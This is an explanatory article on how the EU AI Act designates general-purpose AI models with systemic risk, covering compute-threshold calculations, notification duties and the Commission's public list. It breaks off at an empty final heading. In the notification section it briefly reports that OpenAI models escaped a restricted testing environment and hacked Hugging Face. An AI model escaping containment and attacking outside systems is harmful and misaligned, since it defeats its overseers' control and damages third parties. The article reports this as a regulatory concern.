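# How the EU AI Act designates general-purpose AI models with systemic risk

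## What the designation is and who takes part in it

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules have taken effect in stages since. Most of the Act concerns AI systems, meaning finished products and services such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications. Its requirements for a system depend on how the system is used. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk, from practices the Act bans down to uses with minimal or no risk.

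Chapter V of the Act covers the large models on which companies build AI systems. Its rules apply to the model itself, however it is later used. They also place extra duties on providers of a small class of very capable models, which the Act calls "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" (systemic-risk models, for short). A model enters this class either because its capabilities are on a par with those of the most advanced models or because the European Commission, the EU's executive body, decides that it belongs there. Strictly speaking, only the Commission's decision is a designation. Classification is the broader term for a model's legal status as a systemic-risk model, however that status arises.

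### The legal definitions

The European Commission's text of *Article 3* defines a general-purpose AI model as one that has significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many kinds of system. The definition excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release. It doesn't include a test for particular models, so the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rule of thumb based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. There are exceptions in both directions. For example, a model that only transcribes speech doesn't count,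 even if its training took ten times that much compute, because it performs only one narrow task.

A systemic risk must meet three conditions. It must be specific to "high-impact capabilities". It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model. The European Commission's announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), gives as examples incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, AI that escapes human control, cyberattacks, the harmful manipulation of people, and threats to their fundamental rights.

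Everything else depends on the remaining term, high-impact capabilities. Under Article 3(64), a model has them if it equals or surpasses the level recorded in the most advanced models of its kind. The definition specifies no task, test or score, only a comparison with other models, so the required level rises as those models improve. The European Commission likewise expects the level to change over time and does not read the phrase as referring to a fixed level of capabilities.

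On the Commission's reading, a company that finishes a model in 2028 with exactly the capabilities of the best 2025 models could argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, although the 2025 models had them. This is a little strange, because the two would be equally good at, say, explaining how to culture a pathogen. There is a case for drawing the line this way. *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, the European Commission's questions and answers, points out that the most advanced models may bring novel risks because they push the state of the art, and that society may adapt to capabilities that have been around for a while. That seems right for some hazards but is much less obvious for others, since a pathogen does not become easier to contain when advice on making it becomes common. The Act does not name any specific capability that is enough to make a model a systemic-risk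 model.

### Two routes into the class

The European Commission's text of *Article 51* sets out two conditions, and either is enough.

Under Article 51(1)(a), a model belongs to the class if it has high-impact capabilities, as judged with appropriate technical tools, including indicators and benchmarks. Because judging capabilities is slow and open to dispute, a model is also presumed to have them under Article 51(2) once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. This compute threshold is a hundred times higher than the rule of thumb for identifying general-purpose models. In early 2025 the European Commission, citing the research group Epoch AI, put the cost of training a model with that much compute at tens of millions of euros. Separate technical rules cover what a provider must count towards the total.

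Article 51(1)(b) covers models that the Commission decides to treat as equivalent to those in point (a). It can act on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists, and it must consider criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, including evaluations of the model's capabilities, its number of users and its access to tools. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this route exists for models that may pose systemic risks without reaching the compute threshold. On a strict reading of Article 51, such a model might already satisfy point (a) if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. But the Commission's guidelines tie the duty to notify to the compute threshold and to certain large modifications of existing models, so such a model is more likely to be classified through a Commission decision.

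The first route needs no decision because point (a) describes a fact about the model. Under Article 51, a model "shall be classified" as a systemic-risk model if it meets the condition. The European Commission takes this to mean that the status and its duties begin as soon as the model meets the condition. The company must then notify the Commission within two weeks. It may argue in its notification that its model is an exception (a rebuttal), but its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. This is workable because the company can calculate the triggering number itself. Developers allocate computing power before a large training run starts, so they can usually predict that a model will reach the threshold.

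If the Commission designates a model for equivalence, the developer's duties start only when the Commission informs it of the decision, because no developer could be expected to know that its model would be found equivalent. The Commission can also designate a model that met the first condition but whose developer failed to report it. In that case, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, so the developer can't postpone them by not reporting.

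Under the first route, high-impact capabilities are defined relative to the most advanced models, but the compute threshold is a fixed number. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for instance as algorithms improve. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets it at 10^25. If the leading models move far beyond that threshold and it isn't raised, the presumption will cover more and more models that are not among the most advanced, and their developers will have to rebut it for each model.

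### What the status requires

Every company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market has some basic duties, such as having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training content. The developer of a systemic-risk model has further duties under *Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu. It must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including risks that arise during development. It must also track serious incidents, report them without undue delay to the Commission and, as appropriate, to national authorities, and keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure against attack. Until a European technical standard exists, a developer can use the Code of Practice, a voluntary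 code from 2025, to show that it complies. A developer that stays outside the Code must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. Developers of open-source models lose their usual exemptions if the model has systemic risk. Article 55 does not require the Commission's permission to release a model.

### Who advises and who decides

The provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name, whether for payment or free of charge. Placing on the market means first making the model available in the EU, for example as a download or through an online interface. The procedure applies to providers wherever they are based, but one based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. The provider estimates the training compute, sends the notification and carries out the evaluations.

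The AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models. Under Article 3(47), it is a function of the Commission, not a separate agency, and any reference to it in the Act means the Commission. A designation is therefore always legally the Commission's own act. Only the Commission has the power to enforce Chapter V. The AI Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, as its Lead Scientific Adviser.

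The scientific panel is the main source of outside expertise. The European Commission's press release, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), announced the appointment of the panel's 60 independent experts on 1 June 2026, for two-year terms. Their subjects include model classification and evaluation methods. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, at least 80% of the members come from countries in the EU, the European Free Trade Association or the European Economic Area, with one to three from each country. The panel can adopt a qualified alert, a reasoned warning about a particular model, but it cannot designate the model itself. The AI Office must process the alert.

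The AI Board consists of representatives of the member states, and it advises and coordinates on the Act. The Commission showed the Board a version of the 2025 guidelines before publishing them, and the Board and the AI Office together assess whether a code of practice is adequate. But *Article 52*, which sets out the procedure for classifying models, gives the Board no vote on a designation.

The Advisory Forum is larger and more general. According to the European Commission's *AI Advisory Forum* page, it has 174 members from civil society, academia and industry, whom the Commission selected from more than 700 applications. The EU's agencies for fundamental rights and for cybersecurity and three European standards organisations have permanent seats. The forum advises the Commission and the AI Board on the Act as a whole, including technical standards. Unlike the scientific panel, it cannot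 issue a qualified alert.

National authorities work mostly on AI systems. In each member state, a market surveillance authority enforces the rules on systems, except where the AI Office does so itself, mainly when one company provides both the system and its underlying model. If a national authority needs a model provider's technical documentation for its own supervision, it can ask the AI Office to request it. The Commission has said that effective enforcement also depends on member states designating these authorities properly and giving them adequate resources, which suggests that some had not yet done so.

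The scientific panel, the AI Board and the Advisory Forum advise, and the Commission decides. However, the Commission's guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Even the moving standard for high-impact capabilities is the Commission's reading of Article 3(64), not a ruling by the court.

### When the rules apply

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025 for models that providers place on the market from that day onwards. The Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when it gained powers to demand information, examine models, order corrective measures and impose fines. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. In December 2026, the provider of a model released in September 2025 must therefore already comply, while the provider of an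 equally capable model released in July 2025 still has eight months to do so.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a simplification law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a note from the law firm Wilson Sonsini, explains that the amendments postponed the main rules on high-risk AI systems but did not change the August 2026 start of enforcement. The AI Office had spent the preceding year holding what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers. The European Commission said in its answer on *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* that it would still use these dialogues first and turn to its formal powers only if needed. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal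 requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, and that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55.

### The question behind the procedure

A general-purpose AI model can become subject to the Act's systemic-risk duties in two ways. If it is above the compute threshold, which the provider determines by counting arithmetic operations, the duties apply at once and nobody has to declare anything. If it is below the threshold, the Commission can designate it based on what it can do and how widely people use it, and the same duties apply from the day the provider learns of the decision.

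It is debatable how much of this public bodies control. Maria Federica Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, objects that providers' own criteria still partly determine what "frontier" and "safe" mean. Providers also choose what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and she argues that no rule requires them to disclose that these are choices. Her objection is weaker for the compute threshold, since legislators set the number and providers can only count compute towards it. It is much stronger for evidence about capabilities, because the provider usually designs the tests, runs them and decides when the results are sufficient.

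## Working out whether a model passes the compute threshold

A provider has to work out for itself whether a model passes 10^25 FLOP, and usually has to do so before training starts. The Act sets this threshold but gives no method for calculating a model's compute. An annex to the European Commission's guidelines sets out what a provider should count and two ways of counting it.

### What goes into the total

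Companies usually train a large model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, which builds its general abilities. In post-training, the company refines the model on selected examples (fine-tuning) or through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training reinforces whatever led to good attempts. The compute threshold applies to the total compute used across both stages. Recital 111, in the Act's preamble, mentions pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material produced by a model). The European Commission derives from this a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

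| Kind of computation | Counts towards 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning of the model itself | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including samples the provider throws away | Yes |
| Training earlier models whose parameters the provider merges into this one or uses as its starting point | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
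| Testing the model, including adversarial testing | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No |
| Training a "parent" model whose outputs this model learns to imitate | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning | No |

A provider need not count the compute used to generate public synthetic data, because it may be unable to tell that data from other public text. It can also leave out exploratory research, because such research improves the model only through what people learn from it. But it must count the compute used to generate samples it discards. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count all 100, since it could not have picked the 10 without the rest.

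Counting the compute used to generate training data can greatly increase the total. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study commissioned from outside experts by the Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for a good move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, roughly 500 times as many as the 10^11 or so needed to learn from that move. A provider that counted only the learning would have left out nearly all the compute. Reinforcement learning for language models also depends on large numbers of generated attempts, though the ratio of generation to learning is usually smaller.

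Unlike the Commission, the experts proposed leaving out the compute used to generate synthetic data that could serve equally well to train other models, just as nobody counts the effort behind human-written text. They acknowledged that recital 111 supports counting it. They also disagreed with the Commission's eventual position on some combined models. Suppose a provider builds one model out of four that it trained separately with 3 × 10^24 FLOP each. Under the Commission's rule, the total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold. If the four become parts of a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only some of its parameters at a time, Erben and colleagues would count only the 3 × 10^24 FLOP of the largest part. They reasoned that such a combination mostly reuses abilities its parts already have, but conceded that a company could exploit this to hide compute.

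### Counting from the model's design

The first method needs only two facts about the model. For a large language model of the standard kind, the European Commission gives the approximation

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training data. Erben and colleagues explain the six. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

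For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of pre-training data, the calculation is 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP. This is 90% of the threshold, so the presumption of high-impact capabilities does not apply. If the company then adds reinforcement learning that takes another 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, the total rises to 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP and the presumption applies, even though reinforcement learning accounts for only a seventh of the compute.

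The formula is meant for models in which every parameter processes every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and only these active parameters should go into the formula, as Erben and colleagues point out. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 100 billion of them for each token would have the same 9 × 10^24 FLOP as the model above. The formula also leaves out some extra computation on long texts, but this rarely makes much difference. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25.

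### Counting from the chips

The second method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

A company can estimate a model's training compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), as N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L is how long they run in seconds, H is each chip's peak number of operations per second, and U is the average share of that peak achieved in practice. Suppose a company runs 10,000 chips for 30 days (2,592,000 seconds) at 40% average utilisation, and each chip has a peak of 10^15 operations per second, roughly that of Nvidia's H100. The total is 10^4 × 2.592 × 10^6 × 10^15 × 0.4, or about 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold of 10^25.

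Utilisation is the hardest of the four to know in advance. Erben and colleagues estimate that it is between 20% and 60% for typical language-model training. At 38% utilisation instead of 40%, the same month of training would use 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP and stay below the threshold.

The number format also affects the total. Chips can usually perform twice as many operations per second if each number takes up half as many bits, and the European Commission counts every operation equally whatever the format. So if the company switched from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers and kept the same utilisation, its month of training would come to about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Counting operations equally is largely fair, because the extra operations provide extra training. According to the JRC's experts, a model trained with more precise numbers performs only marginally better at the same FLOP total.

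Neither method is exact. When Erben and colleagues compared the two for 23 models, the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They recommended that providers report both and use the geometric mean, which would also help regulators spot suspicious figures. The Commission chose a lighter rule, under which a provider may use any method if, in its best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30%, and should document its assumptions. That margin is tighter than the average gap between the two methods, but the 23 comparisons relied on details that companies had disclosed. A provider with its own training logs should be able to estimate compute more accurately.

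The annex contains no rule for an estimate whose 30% margin straddles the threshold. If a provider estimates 9 × 10^24 FLOP, for example, the true figure could be as high as 1.17 × 10^25. A cautious provider would notify the Commission anyway, but others could defend the estimate as their best judgement. The provider also holds most of the information behind the estimate. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter to EU leaders from several civil society groups, who object that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute.

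### One model over its whole life

Providers often keep training a model after they release it, so a sound estimate can go out of date. The European Commission considers a model's lifecycle to start with the large pre-training run and to include everything the provider later does to the model. A new version number doesn't reset the compute count. If the company in the first example released its model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and did the reinforcement learning six months later, the model would pass the threshold while already on the market. Providers below the threshold are therefore supposed to monitor their compute throughout the model's lifecycle.

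This is slightly in tension with recital 111, which refers to activities that enhance a model's capabilities "prior to deployment". A provider could argue that those words exclude training after the first release. The Commission could reply that the provider also deploys each updated version, and that a company could otherwise release an early version just to keep later training out of the count. The second argument seems strong, but the guidelines are only the Commission's interpretation.

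Treating every update as the same model can also help a provider. The Commission applies the August 2027 deadline for older models to their entire lifecycle, so a company that keeps improving a model from July 2025 still has until August 2027 to comply. If it starts a new pre-training run, the result is a new model and the duties apply from release.

### When another company changes the model

The European Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new model only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rule of thumb is that the company becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For an original trained with 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP, the modification would have to use more than 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

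If a company adapting a model has not been told how much compute went into the original and can't estimate it, a fallback limit applies. The limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original is a systemic-risk model, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) if it is any other general-purpose model. The fallback can be far stricter than the main rule. In the example above, it would cut the limit to a quarter, so developers of large modifications have good reason to ask the original provider for its figure.

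If a company modifies a systemic-risk model and passes the limit, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, so the company must notify the Commission and meet the systemic-risk duties. The justification is that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large change would affect the risks. Few modifications reach this size, and the Commission describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

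The rule seems to leave a gap just below the compute threshold. If an unrelated company carries out the extra 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning on the 9 × 10^24 FLOP model, the combined total is still 1.05 × 10^25. But the modification uses only a sixth of the original compute, which is below the one-third rule of thumb, so the second company does not count as a provider. The first company has trained nothing above the threshold. There may therefore be nobody obliged to notify the Commission, even though the same model would have been subject to the systemic-risk duties if one company had built it. The one-third figure is only indicative, and the Commission could assess such a case individually if it found out about it.

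Compute is also a doubtful measure of how much a modification changes a model. Erben and colleagues cite an experiment in which fine-tuning with about 2% of the original training compute raised a small model's accuracy on a mathematics test from 45% to 68%. A gain on one narrow benchmark is weak evidence of a change in general ability, but a modification aimed at one dangerous skill could also be narrow and require little compute. Another report in the Joint Research Centre's October 2025 collection of six studies proposes judging modified models by changes in their behaviour instead.

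### Is compute a good stand-in for capability?

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) made an early case for using compute to decide which models to regulate. Training compute is a single quantity that correlates with capabilities and risks, and companies can measure it early and outsiders can verify it. Heim and Koessler considered it the most suitable metric then available for identifying models that deserve further scrutiny. Heim later co-wrote the JRC study, so the two works are not independent endorsements.

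There is good evidence that compute correlates with capability in pre-training. The JRC study reproduces data on 231 language models, in which models trained with more compute were clearly better at predicting text. Compute also rises with spending, so a high threshold mostly spares small developers. A company can't easily avoid the threshold by cutting compute, at least under the training methods of the time, because this tends to make the model worse.

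According to Erben and colleagues, training compute only weakly predicts a model's average performance over many tasks, and it does not reliably predict performance on any one task. Many systemic risks depend on particular skills, such as finding software vulnerabilities, so two models with the same training compute could differ a great deal in how dangerous they are.

Algorithmic progress also makes compute a less reliable measure of capability. Better data, designs and training methods let developers reach the same capabilities with less compute each year, so newer models trained with just under 10^25 FLOP are more capable than older ones. The JRC's experts did not think this had made the threshold useless, because companies had mostly used their efficiency gains to build larger models.

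Distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger one, poses a more direct problem. Suppose a company uses 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train a parent model with a trillion parameters, then uses that model to generate a trillion tokens of private training data. At two operations per parameter per token, generating the data takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Training a student with 50 billion parameters on that data takes another 3 × 10^23. The student's total is 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a quarter of the threshold, because the parent's training does not count. Yet the student may have many of the parent's abilities. The guidelines treat a provider's later development of a model as part of one lifecycle, so it is unclear whether a student made by the same company is a separate model. If it is part of the parent's lifecycle, it shares the parent's status. That argument is much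 harder to make if another company trains the student.

OpenAI's o1 and later models work through a problem at length before they answer, and they often do better with more time. Almost none of this computation counts toward the threshold, because it is not training. The reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason does count. Erben and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of its R1 model's compute for post-training. They say they would probably not have predicted this shift a year earlier.

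These objections matter most if the threshold is meant to mark a fixed level of capability. The JRC's experts recommend using it more modestly, to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models so that regulators can examine them properly. For that purpose, compute only has to rank models roughly. This use also fits the Act, which defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models of the time. This approach would stop working if companies kept reusing the same base models and made them much more capable through post-training that takes little compute. The experts saw no sign of this in 2025, but they also wrote that their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier, so this finding may soon be out of date.

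### Whether to move the threshold

The compute used to train notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, according to the JRC study. Two more years at that rate would multiply it by 16 to 25. Erben and colleagues therefore recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. They argued that 10^25 would capture too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that regulators could not examine them all thoroughly. At 10^26, the presumption would not cover Llama 3.1 405B or either model in the worked examples above.

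It is unclear how many models exceed the current threshold. The JRC study forecast the cumulative number at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and its estimates ranged from 25 to 2,007 models. Later counts are far below the high end of that range, but they disagree. Tech Jack Solutions' *12 AI Models Now Exceed the EU AI Act's Systemic Risk Threshold* (2026) attributed a count of 12 "notable" models to Epoch AI in April. In May, Tech Jack Solutions' *Models Above EU AI Act Systemic Risk Threshold Have More Than Doubled* (2026) attributed a count of more than 30 to Epoch AI. Both figures are secondhand, and the first may use a narrower definition. Outside counts can also miss models, because developers rarely publish their training compute.

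Even the higher figure is near the bottom of the forecast range, which weakens the argument that regulators would be overwhelmed, at least as of spring 2026. But 30 models is already more than the 10 to 20 that the experts had in mind. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months.

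The Commission would update the threshold under Article 51(3) through a delegated act, which it adopts itself but which the European Parliament or the Council can block. The Article mentions algorithmic improvements and increased hardware efficiency as reasons for a change, but these can justify opposite changes. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold if the goal is to keep covering models with the same capabilities, while cheaper computing is a reason to raise it if the goal is to keep covering only the leading models.

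The Commission does not appear to have used its power to change the threshold, and we know of no change since the consolidated text of July 2026. According to Bertuzzi, experts and EU governments had urged an update by April, but the Commission had not committed to one. One argument for delay is that companies plan training runs months ahead and need to know which rules will apply. Another is that raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP would free every model between those values from the presumption. Some of these models may be very capable because of algorithmic progress, and the Commission would have to find and designate them one by one.

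Article 51(3) also allows the Commission to supplement the compute threshold with benchmarks and other indicators. Another study in the JRC's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes doing this by combining results from varied existing benchmarks into a simpler measure of general capability. This measure could identify models, such as distilled ones, that are more capable than their training compute suggests. However, before training a model, a company can calculate the compute from its plans but can only forecast the score. As of July 2026, Article 51 itself did not specify a benchmark.

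## Notifying the Commission and publishing the list

Under Article 52(1), a provider whose estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities or it becomes known that the model will meet it. This usually becomes known before the model meets the condition.

### When the two weeks begin

According to the Act's preamble (*Recital 112*, available online from Mishcon de Reya), companies allocate computing power before they train a large model, so they can know before training ends that it will pass the threshold. Because this planning happens before the large pre-training run starts, the European Commission wants providers, in its guidelines, to estimate the total computing power before then and to notify it within two weeks if the estimate is above the threshold.

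The Commission also asks for less certainty than the Act seems to. Article 52(1) refers to the moment when it "becomes known" that a model will meet the condition, but the Commission may consider it enough that the provider can reasonably foresee that the model is reasonably likely to meet it. On this reading, a company that sees a 70% chance of passing the threshold should probably notify the Commission, even though it doesn't know that the model will pass.

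Early notice lets the AI Office prepare for a release and start talking to the provider. This matters most for open-source models, because safeguards are much harder to add once anyone can download the model.

The duty is a little awkward to apply during training, because a provider is by definition someone who places a model on the market, and that hasn't happened yet. The European Commission therefore looks at what the company intends, and asks for notice of models "to be placed on the EU market". A company that trains a very large model purely for its own research thus seems to have no duty to notify until it plans an EU release.

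That leaves out some models that can already do damage. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a restricted testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A New York Times report, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), said enforcement was unclear because the Act generally exempts testing before release. Through notification, the AI Office can at least learn that such a model is coming, provided the company intends to release it in the EU.

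### What the provider sends

The notification must include the estimated training compute in FLOP, to two significant figures (the European Commission's example is 2.3 × 10^25), and describe how the provider arrived at it, including any approximations. The estimate may be less precise than two significant figures imply, because the permitted margin of error is 30%. A reported 2.3 × 10^25 could mean anything from about 1.6 × 10^25 to 3.0 × 10^25.

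The minimum notification doesn't have to describe what the model can do. Providers include benchmark scores and capability forecasts only if they argue that their model shouldn't be classed among models with systemic risk. So the AI Office could receive a complete notification and learn little more than that a very large training run is coming.

Providers must notify the European Commission through EU SEND, a platform that protects the confidentiality and authenticity of documents, according to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page. A provider based outside the EU can have its authorised representative submit the notification. Providers also use EU SEND to report serious incidents.

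The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) deals mainly with evaluations and fines, but its rules on sending documents apply, as worded, to anything a company transmits to the Commission, including notifications. Documents need a qualified electronic signature and count as received on the day the Commission acknowledges them, so a provider that files at the last minute may miss the deadline. A file that doesn't open, contains malware or has a signature the Commission can't verify doesn't count as received, although the sender gets a chance to fix it.

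### An example with dates

Suppose a company plans to release a new model in the EU in early 2027. It reserves 20,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, for 45 days and expects 40% utilisation. If it does no other training, the total is 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Date in 2026 | What happens |
|---|---|
| Friday 4 September | The company reserves the chips and calculates the total |
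| Monday 7 September | The two-week period starts |
| Monday 21 September | Last day to notify |
| Monday 5 October | The large pre-training run starts |
| Monday 19 October | The model passes 10^25 FLOP and the systemic-risk duties begin |
| Thursday 19 November | The run ends |

The period starts on the Monday because, under the implementing regulation, time periods in the Act begin on the working day after the event. If the company notifies on the last day, the Commission learns about the model two weeks before training starts and four weeks before the model passes the threshold. The company doesn't have to wait for a reply before it starts training, since Article 52 doesn't require approval.

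The notification deadline depends on when the company "knew" that the model would meet the compute threshold. The guidelines say only that it should make its estimate before the run starts. If it reserved the chips in early September but put off the calculation until Friday 2 October, it could argue that its deadline was 19 October, two weeks into the run. The Commission could reply that anyone who reserves 20,000 chips for 45 days can calculate the total compute the same day. I think the Commission's argument is stronger, because the recital ties a provider's knowledge to the allocation of compute.

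A company that ignored its own plans and waited for the model to pass the threshold would notify in early November, with about two-thirds of the training done, which would clearly be too late. Even 21 September may be too late for the company in the table, because two weeks is a maximum and it had its figure on the 4th.

### When the estimate turns out too low

A company can miss the deadline by accident. In the earlier example, 10,000 chips running for 30 days at 38% utilisation stay just below the threshold, so the company has nothing to notify. If its engineers then achieve 41%, the total will be 1.06 × 10^25. They would probably see this in the first days of training, and the two weeks would start then, not at the end of the run. This is why the European Commission tells providers below the threshold to monitor both their actual and expected compute.

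Training after release also counts toward the threshold, and small updates are easier to overlook than one large one. Suppose a company releases a model at 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 2 × 10^23 every month. After four months the total is 1.01 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. No single update looks like a decision to cross it, and the people who run the updates may never have seen the original estimate. If the company fixed the schedule in advance, it could arguably have foreseen the result from the start.

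Mistakes in counting training compute are hardest to repair with open-source models. If a company recounts after publishing a model's parameters and gets 1.1 × 10^25 floating-point operations, which is above the Act's threshold of 10^25, it can still notify the Commission, but it can't take back the copies that other people have downloaded.

Some low estimates may be deliberate. A company that expects to use 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP could choose convenient assumptions, arrive at 9 × 10^24 and still be within the 30% margin. The Commission asks for the provider's best judgement, so this would not be honest compliance. Proving that the company did this deliberately would require its documented assumptions and probably its training logs.

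### When a provider stays silent

Failing to notify the Commission doesn't postpone a provider's systemic-risk duties, and the provider also risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission expected providers that were already training or planning general-purpose AI models with systemic risk on 2 August 2025 to notify it within two weeks of that date. It could designate models from that day, but could not impose fines until a year later.

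Waiting is unlikely to free a provider from the risk of a fine for failing to notify the Commission. Under the Commission's implementing regulation, the Commission has five years to impose a fine, and for continuing conduct the five years start only when the conduct stops. Failure to notify seems to be continuing conduct, although the regulation doesn't say so explicitly. If it is, the five years don't start while the provider still hasn't notified the Commission.

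The Commission can ask for a model's technical documentation to find out whether the model meets the systemic-risk criteria. It says this documentation must cover the computational resources used. Mätzler takes the AI Office's first formal information requests as a sign that the office expects providers to have checked their models against the criteria. Open-source models below the threshold can be exempt from the documentation requirement, but their parameters are public, so outsiders can estimate the compute if the developer also discloses the amount of training data.

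For closed models, the best source of information about training compute is probably an insider, because an engineer who has seen the training plan knows far more about it than any customer does. The European Commission has launched a whistleblower tool that lets people working with model providers report possible violations securely.

Companies that build on a model can complain about infringements of Articles 53 to 55, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel downstream providers using general purpose AI models* page. This doesn't cover the duty to notify, which is in Article 52. A customer could instead complain that the provider had not evaluated the model's systemic risks under Article 55, which would also raise the question of whether the model is in the class, but the customer would need some reason to suspect that the model was above the threshold.

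The AI Office also has limited staff to follow up such leads. Its AI safety unit had about 40 people in autumn 2026, according to the same New York Times report that Uuk summarises.

### The public list

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to ensure that a list of systemic-risk models is published, and to keep it up to date. The Article sets no date for the first version and does not specify what information the list must include about each model. In doing so, the Commission must respect intellectual property rights, confidential business information and trade secrets.

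This exception reads more naturally as a limit on the details in the list than as a reason to have no list. The name of a model that millions of people use is not a secret. But when a company notifies the Commission of a model before training it, competitors would like to know that the run is planned, how large it is and when it will end, so the Commission could reasonably leave that model off the list until release. Listing even just a model's name reveals that it probably took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, but for a leading model this would surprise nobody.

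As of early December 2026, the European Commission does not appear to have published the list. Its page on Article 52 links to the guidelines but not to a list of models. When the Commission announced the start of enforcement, it published a different list, of more than 180 organisations that had signed a voluntary code on labelling AI-generated content. The Commission's *Call for participants*, a notice of 27 November 2026 about a workshop on evaluating systemic-risk models, discusses the models only as a class.

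There is also no public count of the notifications received. Citing the German technology news site heise, Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, the Commission declined even to say which model versions were available in the EU.

The AI Office presumably has its own working list. In August it sent extra questions to providers of systemic-risk models, so it must have had some idea of who they were, whether from notifications or its own research. Outside counts of models above the threshold are a poor guide to the number of notifications, because some of those models may not be on the EU market and the transition period for older models has not ended.

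That transition period and any unresolved rebuttals could explain an incomplete list, but they are a weaker explanation for having no list at all. The fallback limit for a company that modifies someone else's model depends on whether the original is a systemic-risk model, and the company has no official list to check. A customer considering a complaint under Article 55 has the same problem. A list would also make it easier to catch providers that fail to notify the Commission, because researchers who estimate training compute could see which large models were missing and ask why.

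## Contesting the classification, before the Commission and in court

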